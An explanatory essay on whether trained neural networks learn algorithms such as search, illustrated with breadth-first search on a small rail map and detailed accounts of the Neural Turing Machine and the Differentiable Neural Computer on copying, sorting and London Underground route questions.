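# Learned versus hand-engineered algorithms: can a trained network discover procedures such as search?

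## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, that reaches an answer by a fixed set of steps. Programmers usually write the steps as code. A neural network instead has a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the network's outputs are right. Sometimes the trained weights carry out a step-by-step procedure that nobody wrote down, called a learned algorithm. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because a network can also give right answers without such a procedure.

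### A route through seven stations

A rail map has seven stations, A to G, and eight direct links: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, C–E, D–F, E–G and F–G. A passenger wants the route from A to G with the fewest links.

Breadth-first search, a standard method for this problem, works outward from the start and keeps two lists. The queue holds stations found but not yet examined. The visited list holds every station found so far, so that none enters the queue twice. At each step the program takes the station at the front of the queue, adds its unvisited neighbors to the back, and notes which station led to each.

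| Step | Station taken | New neighbors | Queue afterwards | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | A | A |
| 1 | A | B, C | B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B | D | C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | C | E | D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | D | F | E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 5 | E | G | F, G | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |

Step 5 reaches G. The notes show that G was reached from E, E from C, and C from A, so the answer is A–C–E–G. This route has three links, and the one through B, D and F has four.

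This is search in the full sense, because the program generates possible paths, keeps track of them, and chooses among them by where they lead. It is also hand-engineered, since a person wrote down its steps. It takes about a dozen lines of code, provably returns a shortest route, and works on a map of any size as long as the computer has enough memory for the two lists.

### What training supplies instead

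A network starts with none of those lines. It receives the map as numbers, such as a 1 for each pair of linked stations and a 0 for each unlinked pair, and combines them with its weights to produce numbers that represent a route. The weights begin at random values, so the first routes are nonsense. A training method called gradient descent measures the error, calculates whether a small change to each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. These steps repeat over thousands or millions of examples, and none of them refers to a queue or a visited list.

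In supervised learning, the examples are inputs paired with correct outputs. Here the examples would be many rail maps, each paired with its shortest route, and the error would be the difference between the network's route and the correct one. Someone has to produce the correct routes, usually by running breadth-first search.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without showing it correct answers. The network, now called an agent, travels the map one link at a time and receives a reward, such as a point for reaching G minus a small penalty for each link. Training makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent is also given no simulator for trying out moves and no planning routine, so any planning it does must have come from training.

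The design of the network also matters. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries an internal state from step to step. The new state depends on the old state and the new item, *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), and the output depends on the state. Such networks are hard to train on long inputs because the effect of an early item on a late output tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network introduced in 1997, eases this problem. It carries a stored value forward unchanged and adds new input only as far as a gate allows, and the network learns when to open the gate (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, *Neural Turing Machines*, 2014).

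A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes all parts of a sequence together in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every position with the others and computes a weighted average of their contents. The network can use any earlier item, so its working storage grows with the input. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps it can carry out before answering when each step depends on the one before.

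A recurrent network has the opposite limitation. It can take as many steps as the input has items, but its state stays the same size. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that this limits the network's ability to copy a string. If the state can take |*S*| different values and the string has *L* symbols from an alphabet of *D*, the network errs on random strings with probability greater than 1 − |*S*|/*D*ᴸ. There are *D*ᴸ possible strings, and once the network has read one, its copy depends only on the state, so it can copy at most |*S*| strings correctly.

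In the paper's experiments, networks were trained to copy strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of the fixed-state networks fell to zero almost as soon as the strings grew longer than 50, while that of the transformers declined gradually. The proof does not account for such an early drop. By the paper's own arithmetic, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the networks had enough capacity but had not learned to use it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found both effects in linear attention, a form of attention that uses less computation and has a fixed-size state. The number of items recalled grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state, but standard language-model training did not reliably develop that recall.

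A fixed-size state limits route-finding, because the list of visited places grows with the map and some maps will always be too large. Other procedures need only a fixed amount of memory. For example, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones takes a single bit, however long the sequence is.

### Three ways to be right

A network that answers correctly on the seven-station map could be doing any of three things.

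The network could store a table of routes. The map has 42 ordered pairs of start and destination, so 42 routes answer every question about it. If a station H is added with links to A and G, the table has no entry for the 14 new pairs, and its old route from A to G is no longer the shortest, because A–H–G takes only two links. A table for every possible map of seven stations would need about 88 million entries, and one for eight stations about 15 billion. The code for breadth-first search stays the same length however many stations the map has.

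The essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes a test for distinguishing a lookup table from a program that computes its answers. No finite number of correct answers can distinguish the two. But if the program's length is known, and it answers more cases than a table of that length could store, it cannot be a plain table. The test has limits, some of which readers raised in the comments. A program may compute part of the answer and look up the rest, as much real software does, and passing the test does not show that the program computes the intended function. The test is also weak for a large network, whose weights could store a very large table.

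Arithmetic shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses addition on a clock face with *p* hours, where the full table has *p*² entries and the rule is one operation. On a five-hour clock, a network that has learned the rule gives 1 for 2 + 4 even if that pair was not in its training examples, while a network that has only memorized those examples has no coherent answer. The two networks may score exactly the same on the training examples.

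A network could also rely on a heuristic, a shortcut that often works but skips the steps that would guarantee a correct answer. For the stations, one heuristic is to always move to the neighbor closest to the destination in a straight line. If the line runs roughly from west to east, this may well find A–C–E–G. On a larger map, it can follow a branch line to a terminus just across a river from the destination, with no way to cross.

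Trained networks do pick up such shortcuts. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes to predict which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind, but they got almost none entirely right when the graphs were two separate chains of ten nodes. The analysis identified the shortcut as treating two nodes as connected if both have many links. This usually works in a random graph, but it fails completely on two tightly linked clusters with no links between them.

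The networks were large enough for the exact method. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can trace connections exactly over paths of up to 3ᴸ links. Two layers can therefore handle nine links, just enough for a chain of ten nodes. The researchers attribute the shortcut to training on graphs with paths too long for the exact method to handle in that many layers. When they removed those graphs, the same two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the separate chains.

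The third possibility, an algorithm, still works on the larger map because its steps don't depend on the number of stations, although it can run out of memory or time.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Length generalization** means staying correct on inputs longer than any in training, and it is the easiest evidence to collect. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on the odd-or-even task using short sequences, up to ten symbols in the run they traced most closely. The networks answered correctly on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. The researchers also tracked the internal states during training. At first the network built a branching tree with a separate state for each sequence, in effect a table. Then states that required the same future answers began to merge, and when only a finite set remained, accuracy jumped at all lengths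 simultaneously. Removing the redundant states left two, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The states merged this way only with enough training data and small enough starting weights. Otherwise the network kept its tree and performed at chance on sequences of 100 symbols.

A network that succeeds on long inputs is unlikely to be using a lookup table, but its success cannot show which rule it learned. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, illustrate this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Infinitely many rules of this kind fit any finite set of examples. The problem also arises in practice, as He and Wu report a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50.

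Failure is also ambiguous, because a network may have learned the correct rule but have too little memory to carry it out. In one experiment, He and Wu trained a controller, the part that operates a memory, on strings of at most five symbols. When they enlarged the memory after training and left the controller unchanged, the system reversed a string of a million symbols. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that two networks may give identical answers on every test even if one uses a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut. The remaining kinds of evidence therefore come from inside the network.

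**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For a route-finding network, a probe might predict which stations are already on a visited list. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, since it may be left over from earlier processing. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from the real one. If a probe scored 90 percent on the real labels and 85 percent on random ones, the result would be weak evidence about the network. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may take a form that the probe cannot pick out.

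**Interventions** directly test whether a network uses the information in its internal activity. Researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose they found the activity that marks station D as visited and switched it on before the search had reached D. A network that runs breadth-first search should then leave D out of its queue, and its route from A to F should change from A–B–D–F to the detour A–C–E–G–F, a change so specific that it is unlikely to match the prediction by accident.

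In practice, interventions give less clear results. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. When they altered its activity using a probe for the movement of boxes, they redirected the agent's next action in 82.5 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent using a probe for the agent's own movement. An intervention that changes nothing is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, since a second pathway may carry the same information. A successful intervention may reveal only part of the mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, an identified group of components typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behavior's variation.

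**Reading the weights** means working out what the network computes from the values of its weights. It is the only one of the four methods that can, in principle, cover inputs nobody has tested. Ye and colleagues could do it for their simplified transformer, whose weights split approximately into two parts. One part carries out the algorithm by passing information only between linked nodes, and the other carries out the shortcut by adding up link counts across the whole graph. When the algorithmic part made up more than roughly 90 percent of the weights by their measure, the network was perfect on the separate chains. Larger networks can seldom be divided this cleanly. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights in the Sokoban network that extend a planned path square by square, but they found no clear meaning for 21 of its 96 internal channels, and they call their account partial.

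### How much of it is learned

Even with all four kinds of evidence, "learned" is a matter of degree, because people always supply something. Sometimes they supply the memory operations. Graves and colleagues' Neural Turing Machine learned to copy and sort short lists using an external memory, separate from its weights. They designed the operations for reading, writing and finding a place in that memory, and the network learned to use them through training. Some of its success beyond the training examples depended on one of these operations, moving to a location by its address. Similarly, He and Wu built their memory from theory and trained only the controller.

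People may also supply the method through the training examples. A network that trains on routes from breadth-first search learns from the output of a hand-engineered algorithm, and one that trains on the contents of the queue at every step learns from the algorithm's intermediate steps. Choosing the training graphs by path length, as Ye and colleagues did, gives the network less help, but it still required someone who knew how far the network could reach. In other systems, people write the search loop and the network only scores the positions that the loop brings up, so training produces only the evaluation of positions.

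## The Neural Turing Machine: copying and sorting learned from examples

Graves and colleagues designed the Neural Turing Machine at Google DeepMind in 2014 and named it after the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. They trained its controller with supervised learning to copy, sort and do similar tasks using an external memory, without showing it the intermediate steps.

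The memory is a table of numbers, which in the experiments had 128 rows of 20 numbers each. The controller is either an LSTM or a feedforward network, and the feedforward network carries no internal state from one step to the next. At every step, the controller receives the next input and whatever it last read from memory. It then produces an output and the numbers that control its read and write heads, which access the memory.

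### A memory that gradient descent can train

An ordinary computer reads or writes one memory location at a time. Gradient descent cannot train a network to pick locations this way, because a slight change to a weight would usually leave the chosen location, and therefore the error, unchanged.

Graves and colleagues therefore made each head act on all the rows at once, to different degrees. A head has a weighting *w*, which gives each row *i* a number *w*(*i*) between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. If *M*(*i*) is the content of row *i*, reading produces a weighted average of the rows:

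*r* = Σᵢ *w*(*i*) *M*(*i*)

Writing takes two steps. The controller supplies an erase vector *e* and an add vector *a*, which are lists of numbers as long as a row. The head first removes part of each row's content and then adds the new content:

*M*′(*i*) = *M*(*i*) × (1 − *w*(*i*) *e*)

*M*″(*i*) = *M*′(*i*) + *w*(*i*) *a*

Take a memory of three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a head with the weighting 0.1, 0.8, 0.1. Reading gives 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.9), which is close to the content of row 2. To replace row 2 with (1, 0), the controller sets *e* to (1, 1) and *a* to (1, 0):

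| Row | Weighting | Before | After erasing | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 3 | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) |

Row 2 ends up close to (1, 0), and row 3's second number is slightly smaller. Row 1 is unchanged only because it already held (1, 0). The write is imprecise, but every result changes smoothly with the weighting, so gradient descent can find which way to adjust it.

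### How a head finds its row

The head computes a new weighting at each step, in four stages. The first is content lookup. The controller produces a key *k*, and the head compares it with every row using cosine similarity, *K*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The weighting favors the best matches:

*w*ᶜ(*i*) = exp(*β K*[*k*, *M*(*i*)]) / Σⱼ exp(*β K*[*k*, *M*(*j*)])

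The number *β* controls how strongly the weighting favors the rows most similar to the key. In the original three-row memory, the key (0, 1) has similarities of 0, 1 and 0.71 with the rows. Setting *β* to 1 spreads the weight across the rows (0.17, 0.47 and 0.35), while setting it to 10 puts nearly all of it on the second row (0.00, 0.95 and 0.05).

The second stage blends this result with the head's previous weighting: *w*ᵍ = *g w*ᶜ + (1 − *g*) *w*ₜ₋₁. The head moves to the row that matches the key when *g* is 1 and stays where it was when *g* is 0.

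Next, the head can shift. The controller spreads a total weight of 1 over the allowed moves, such as one row back, no move and one row forward, and the head applies them all in proportion:

*w̃*(*i*) = Σⱼ *w*ᵍ(*j*) *s*(*i* − *j*)

If the head is entirely on row 1, and the controller gives 0.8 to moving forward and 0.1 each to staying put and moving back, the result is the weighting in the table: 0.1, 0.8, 0.1. The last row gets 0.1 because moving back from row 1 leads to it. A second such shift would leave only 0.66 on the intended row, and each later shift would spread the weighting further.

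The last stage corrects this by raising each number to a power *γ* of at least 1 and rescaling:

*w*(*i*) = *w̃*(*i*)ᵞ / Σⱼ *w̃*(*j*)ᵞ

With *γ* = 2, the weighting 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 becomes roughly 0.015, 0.97, 0.015.

The designers fixed these formulas, and training adjusts only the network that produces *k*, *β*, *g*, *s*, *γ*, *e* and *a* at each step. The size of that network does not depend on the number of rows. For copying, the version with a feedforward controller had 17,162 adjustable numbers, while the plain LSTM that Graves and colleagues trained for comparison had about 1.35 million.

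### Copying

In the copy task, the machine received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, and had to output the sequence without further input. The training sequences were 1 to 20 vectors long. The Neural Turing Machine learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error, but the two differed more on longer sequences. The LSTM failed soon after length 20, and it got less of the beginning right as the sequences grew. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it got a few more bits wrong and made one larger error when it output a vector twice, which put every later vector one place late. Beyond 128 vectors it would have run out of memory rows and started to overwrite the beginning of the sequence.

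The original architecture can learn to copy long sequences without duplicating a vector. In *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016), Janez Aleš retrained it, also on sequences of length up to 20, and tested it on 10,000 sequences of length 120. The network got one bit wrong in 36 of them and made no other errors. Aleš had kept all vector sequences with equally many zeros and ones out of training and tested only on those, so no test sequence had appeared in training.

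From plots of the memory during one test sequence, Graves and colleagues inferred that the network runs this program:

1. Go to a starting row.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector to the current row and move forward one row.
3. Return to the starting row.
4. Read the current row, output its content, move forward one row, and repeat.

"Neural Turing Machines" notes that a programmer would write much the same procedure in a low-level language. The jump back in step 3 uses content lookup, and the steps forward use shifts. In the plots, the weighting is concentrated on a single row and moves forward one row at each step. The network reads the rows in the order it wrote them, and the vectors it reads match the ones it added.

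This is much better evidence than correct answers alone, because it shows where the network stores each vector and when it retrieves it. But Graves and colleagues only observed the memory. They could have tested the inferred program by moving the read head forward an extra row halfway through the output. If the network runs that program, it should then skip one vector and output the rest one place early. The error at length 120 looks like the opposite case, because a read head that failed to advance once would read the same row twice. The error also shows that the network follows the four steps only approximately, since following them exactly would never duplicate a vector.

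A different training method led to a similar program. Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi (2017), in *HyperENTM*, used heads that access exactly one row of memory. Gradient descent cannot train such heads, so they found the weights by simulated evolution, keeping and mutating the networks that copied best. In a recorded run, the head jumped exactly once, when the signal to start the output arrived. The training sequences had at most ten vectors. Of the 112 evolved networks that solved the task, 106 also copied sequences of 100 vectors perfectly, although more than half of these were for the easiest version, with one-bit vectors.

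### Repeating, recalling and counting

The repeat copy task adds a number that specifies how many times the network should output the sequence before emitting an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained on sequences of up to ten vectors and up to ten repetitions. Both the Neural Turing Machine and the LSTM solved the task within that range. When they doubled the sequence length, the Neural Turing Machine was still almost perfect and the LSTM failed. When they doubled the number of repetitions, the Neural Turing Machine kept copying fairly accurately but could not count the repetitions correctly, emitting the end marker after every one beyond the eleventh.

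In programming terms, the network had learned the body of the loop but not a general counter. The researchers suspected that the input format was the cause, because the repetition count was given as a single rescaled number, and networks often handle such numbers badly outside the range they trained on. Results from Aleš suggest that a large count is not the only cause of errors. His network made at least one error in 4,418 of 10,000 cases when it repeated ten vectors 20 times, but in only 104 of 10,000 when it repeated 20 vectors 20 times.

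In the associative recall task, the network received a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, followed by one of those items as a query. It had to output the item that came after the query item in the list. The Neural Turing Machine learned this almost perfectly in about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not after a million. Training lists had two to six items, and the version with a feedforward controller remained nearly perfect on lists of 12.

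The memory plots suggest that the controller writes a compressed summary of each item's three vectors after reading the item. When the query arrives, the controller appears to compute the same summary, find the matching row by content lookup, and shift forward by one to reach the next item. Programmers use a similar technique when they store records under a short code computed from each record's content.

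In another task, the network had to predict the next bit in a random sequence in which the chance of a one depended on the previous five bits. The best estimate of that chance has an exact formula, (*N*₁ + ½) / (*N*₁ + *N*₀ + 1), where *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the number of times the same five bits have already been followed by a one and by a zero. The network seemed to use rows of its memory as counters, one for each pattern of five bits. It did slightly better than the LSTM but was never as accurate as the formula, and in one case it apparently made a mistake because it looked up the wrong row.

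### Sorting

In the sorting task, the network received 20 binary vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would discover heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a tree, here four levels deep. Instead, it seemed to use each vector's priority directly to choose which row of memory to write to. They fitted a straight line to the priorities and the rows, and it predicted the rows closely. After writing, the network read the rows in order.

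Most programmers would sort a list by calling a routine that comes with their language. Python's is a form of merge sort, which sorts short runs and merges them, and C++'s standard routine combines quicksort, heap sort and insertion sort. These methods compare items in pairs, and any method that does so needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons to sort *n* items in the worst case. Distribution sorts, such as radix sort, use the items' values to decide where they go, and can be faster when the values have few digits. *PCF Learned Sort* (Sato and Matsui, 2024) reviews both families.

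The network's method is a kind of distribution sort. The most similar coded algorithm is Learned Sort, from 2019, which estimates *F*(*x*), the fraction of items no larger than *x*, and places each of the *n* items near position *nF*(*x*). For priorities spread evenly between −1 and 1, *F*(*x*) is the linear function (*x* + 1)/2, so among 20 such items, one with priority 0.5 belongs near position 15. A linear rule is therefore a good first step for the lists in this experiment, but it depends on how the priorities are distributed. If most of them were close to zero, the same rule would place most vectors in a few rows in the middle.

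Placement alone isn't enough to sort the vectors, even with evenly spread priorities. If the network used all 128 rows, two of the 20 vectors would still fall on the same row in more than three lists out of four. The straight line therefore doesn't show how the network handles near ties, or whether it gets them wrong. Hand-written code has to handle such collisions explicitly. Kristo, Vaidya and Kraska (2021) redesigned Learned Sort in *Defeating duplicates* because equal items all received the same predicted position and overfilled its storage. Both versions end with an insertion sort that moves any misplaced item to its correct position, so the order is guaranteed and the estimates affect only the speed. Sato and Matsui proved that their variant takes at most on the order of *n* log *n* steps, however bad its estimates are. The Neural Turing Machine has no equivalent final pass to correct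 misplaced items.

Graves and colleagues reported no sorting tests on longer lists, and later results on such lists are poor. *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory* (2024) included sorting by bell-curve priorities among harder tasks on which the Neural Turing Machine and similar designs did not generalize well to extreme lengths. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) trained several designs to output the four lowest-priority vectors from lists of 4 to 16. On lists of 50, their new design got 72.1 percent right, while the Differentiable Neural Computer, the 2016 successor to the Neural Turing Machine, got 55.8 percent, little better than guessing. The memories had only 26 places, but that is enough for this task, because a program needs to keep only the four lowest-priority vectors found so far.

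The Neural Turing Machine is also slow, because each head touches every row of memory at every step. Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016) noted in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* that copying *n* vectors therefore takes on the order of *n*² operations if the memory is as long as the sequence. A simple loop needs *n*. Their alternative arranges the memory as a binary tree. The network starts at the root and chooses left or right at each branch, so it reaches any of *n* places in about log *n* choices. It learned from inputs and outputs alone to sort in *n* log *n* time, and it generalized well to lists two to four times longer than those in training.

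In a small trained version, they found that one of the numbers stored at each branch recorded which side held the smallest remaining item. The network followed these markers to the next item in order, much as a tree-based sort does. Graves and colleagues had hoped to see a tree method emerge from a flat table of rows, but here it emerged in a network whose designers had supplied the tree.

### What the designers supplied

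The same question applies to the copy program, since the Neural Turing Machine began training with operations for jumping to a matching row and for moving one row forward or back. Graves and colleagues found that a built-in way to move by location was "essential for some forms of generalisation", although content lookup would have been enough in principle, because each row could store its own position in its content. They also judged that the copying loop would not extend to long sequences without shifts relative to the head's previous position, and that the head would probably lose its focus over time without the sharpening stage. They did not publish results for machines without these parts.

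Faria and Candido Junior (2026) provide a partial test in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*. They trained an improved version of the original machine, and a simplified one without content lookup, on six tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols. The simplified machine's heads can only stay in place or move one row. On inputs of 41 to 120 symbols, the best runs of both machines were perfect on every task, including reversing a string and writing it out twice. The best LSTM runs averaged at most 14 percent and the best transformer runs at most 65 percent.

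This suggests that the supplied movements account for much of the success on long inputs. To reverse a string, a head only has to move forward while writing and backward while reading. The experiment did not include associative recall, where content lookup seems essential. In four of the tasks, not including reversing and duplicating, the answers were also easier to produce step by step. For odd-or-even, for example, the training outputs gave the running answer after every symbol.

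The controller may have little left to learn when the movements are supplied. The networks that Merrild and colleagues evolved with their main method had no hidden units, so each output was a simple weighted combination of the inputs. To copy a sequence, such a network only has to pass each vector to the memory, keep the head moving, and jump when the signal arrives. Nobody wrote down that combination of steps, so it is a learned algorithm by the definition used here, but it is a short program made from instructions that people chose because they suit such programs.

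Even so, training often fails to find it. In Faria and Candido Junior's experiments, only 35 percent of the runs with the standard machine, and 55 percent with the simplified one, were perfect on the longer inputs. Graves and colleagues released no code, and many of other people's versions were unstable or did not reproduce the results, according to Collier and Beel's *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018). They traced much of the difficulty to the memory's initial values. Five of the seven public versions they found started with random values, and their own network failed to learn copying in the time allowed when it started that way. When every entry started at one millionth, it learned reliably, and they reproduced the results for copying, repeat copying and recall. They did not attempt sorting.

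Blurred memory access is also a design choice. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) instead gave the network heads that access a single place at a time, and trained their movements by reinforcement learning. With this design, the computation needed for each access often doesn't depend on the size of the memory. The network learned to reverse sequences, copy them repeatedly, and do a few other tasks of similar difficulty. Andrychowicz and Kurach compared both approaches on their tree memory. The blurred version was slightly easier to train, but the version that made definite choices generalized better to larger memories.

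Moving to the next row works well for lists, where the next item is always stored there. On a rail map, a station can have several neighbors, and their records may be anywhere in memory. To handle such data, the Differentiable Neural Computer adds a way to find free rows and tracks the order in which the network wrote to them.

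## The Differentiable Neural Computer: train routes and block puzzles

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), Google DeepMind's successor to the Neural Turing Machine, in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. They trained it to answer questions about maps and family trees and to solve block puzzles. Like the earlier machine, the DNC reads and writes in a blurred way and can look up rows by content, but its heads cannot step to the neighboring row. Instead, one new mechanism finds free rows for writing and another records the order of writes.

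### Free rows and the order of writes

The Neural Turing Machine stored a sequence in consecutive rows, which caused three problems. Nothing prevented a new block of rows from overwriting an old one. The network could not mark a row as free again, so a long input could fill the memory. And when the write head jumped to another part of the memory, the network kept no record of which row it had come from.

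Allocation solves the first two problems. The DNC keeps a usage number *u* between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing to a row with weight *w* raises its usage to *u* + *w* − *uw*, and after reading a row the controller can lower its usage again. To find space for new content, the DNC sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the *j*th row in that order the weight

*a*ⱼ = (1 − *u*ⱼ) × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ⱼ₋₁

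If three rows have usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all of the new content goes to the emptiest row. If every usage is 1, all the weights are zero, and the controller has to free a row before it can allocate one. Sorting is not smooth, because a tiny change in usage can swap two rows. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they calculated gradients, and this did not seem to affect learning. In one test, a DNC with only ten rows copied a series of sequences with 50 vectors in all. It freed each row immediately after reading it and then reused it.

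The third problem calls for a record of the order of writes. The DNC keeps a table *L* with one entry for every pair of rows, and *L*(*i*, *j*) is close to 1 if row *i* was the next one written after row *j*. A second weighting, *p*, marks the row written most recently. Each write with weighting *w* updates the table:

*L*′(*i*, *j*) = (1 − *w*(*i*) − *w*(*j*)) *L*(*i*, *j*) + *w*(*i*) *p*(*j*)

The first term removes old links to and from the row that the head is writing to, and the second adds a link from the previous row. If the head writes to row 5, then row 2, then row 9, the table has a 1 at *L*(2, 5) and at *L*(9, 2). Multiplying a read head's weighting by the table moves the head from row 5 to row 2, and doing so again moves it to row 9. Swapping the table's rows and columns moves the head through the rows in reverse order. The table still links two successive writes if there is a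 pause between them, because *p* changes only when the head writes.

Each read head can therefore go backward (*b*) or forward (*f*) in the order of writing, or find a row by content (*c*). The controller blends these three read modes with weights that add up to 1:

*w* = *π*₁ *b* + *π*₂ *c* + *π*₃ *f*

With these modes, a head can find the beginning of a stored list by content and then follow the links.

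### Training on random graphs

For the map questions, Graves and colleagues used supervised learning on random graphs. They scattered points in a square, linked each point to its nearest neighbors, and labeled the points and links with random numbers. The network received each graph as an unordered list of triples, each giving a link's start, destination and label. A triple from the London Underground would be (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central). The triples contain no coordinates, so the network could not use straight-line distance to the destination as a heuristic.

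The researchers trained networks on three kinds of question:

- **Traversal** questions give a starting point and a list of link labels, and the network has to name every point along the way.
- **Shortest-path** questions give a start and a destination, and the network has to produce a route with the fewest links.
- **Inference** questions give a starting point and a relation, such as "maternal great uncle", and the network has to name the point that the relation leads to. Each of 400 relations stood for a fixed chain of two to five links. The network never saw these chains and had to learn them from the answers.

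After a shortest-path or inference question, the network had ten steps without input before it had to answer. The researchers called this the planning phase. They trained the network on a curriculum of lessons with gradually larger graphs and harder questions, and found the curriculum essential for all the graph tasks.

On traversal, the DNCs reached an average accuracy of 98.8 percent on the final lesson after about a million examples. The best LSTM from an extensive search over settings averaged only 37 percent on the first lesson after almost two million. The researchers then tested the DNCs, without retraining, on the interchange stations of central London, which gave 84 triples, and on an invented family tree with 54.

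| Test | Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| London Underground | Seven-step traversal | 98.8% |
| London Underground | Four-step shortest path | 55.3% |
| Family tree | Four-step relation | 81.8% |

The network had never seen either graph, so memorized answers cannot explain these results. But the random training graphs included shortest paths of up to five links, so this did not test whether the network could find longer shortest paths than those it trained on.

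### One journey through the memory

In one of the traversal questions, the journey starts at Victoria and takes seven steps:

| Step | Line to take | Station reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victoria, northbound | Green Park |
| 2 | Victoria, northbound | Oxford Circus |
| 3 | Central, eastbound | Tottenham Court Road |
| 4 | Northern, southbound | Leicester Square |
| 5 | Piccadilly, westbound | Piccadilly Circus |
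| 6 | Bakerloo, northbound | Oxford Circus |
| 7 | Central, eastbound | Tottenham Court Road |

As the map arrives, the write head stores each triple in a separate row, then does the same with each of the seven instructions. When the network answers, one read head follows the forward links through the instructions, and another finds stations by content lookup. At the last step, the current station is Oxford Circus and the instruction is to take the Central line eastbound. The controller produces a key that contains this station and line but no destination. The best match is the row that holds the complete triple, which supplies the destination, Tottenham Court Road.

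To interpret the memory, Graves and colleagues trained a probe on 40,000 vectors that the network had written, each paired with the triple the network received at that step. They then applied the probe to the lookup key and to the row that the key retrieved. The read weightings show which row the network actually read, which a probe alone cannot show. The researchers also changed the number of rows in a network trained with 256. The size of graph it could handle rose and fell with the number of rows, which supports the conclusion that each triple has its own row.

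This is good evidence that the network learned an algorithm that stores a map and looks up one link after another. But a traversal question already specifies the route, so answering it takes no search. Only the shortest-path questions require the network to choose where to go.

### Finding the shortest route

The network learned from a hand-engineered planner how to find shortest paths. At each step of an answer, the network chose a link from its current station, and the planner calculated a correct choice for comparison. During training, some moves came from the planner and some from the network, so the network was also trained to continue from its own mistakes, with the planner calculating a new shortest path each time.

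The researchers also restricted the output to links that leave the current station, so the network could not output a nonexistent link. An October 2016 Scientific American article, *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground*, reported that the system solved such problems "without any predefined rules". Nobody gave the network a procedure for finding routes, but the planner, the restriction to valid links and the memory operations were all predefined.

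The restriction alone explains little of the 55.3 percent. If every station had four outgoing links and only one was correct at each step, random valid moves would find a four-link route once in 256 attempts. But the network still failed on almost half of the questions, while breadth-first search would have answered them all correctly.

Graves and colleagues suggested that the network explores outward from both the start and the destination until it finds a connection. This method, called bidirectional search, can save a lot of work. With four links per station, a search from one end to a depth of four examines up to 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 links, while two searches that meet in the middle examine up to 2 × (4 + 16) = 40.

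The evidence for this suggestion is a visualization of the rows that a trained network reads and writes while solving a problem on a random graph. During the planning phase, the network reads links attached to the two ends, then links farther away. It also writes to some of these rows, which the researchers thought might mark the links as visited. Such marks would be a learned counterpart to the visited list in breadth-first search. The researchers did not report changing the supposed marks to see whether the route changed, so the two-ended search remains a hypothesis.

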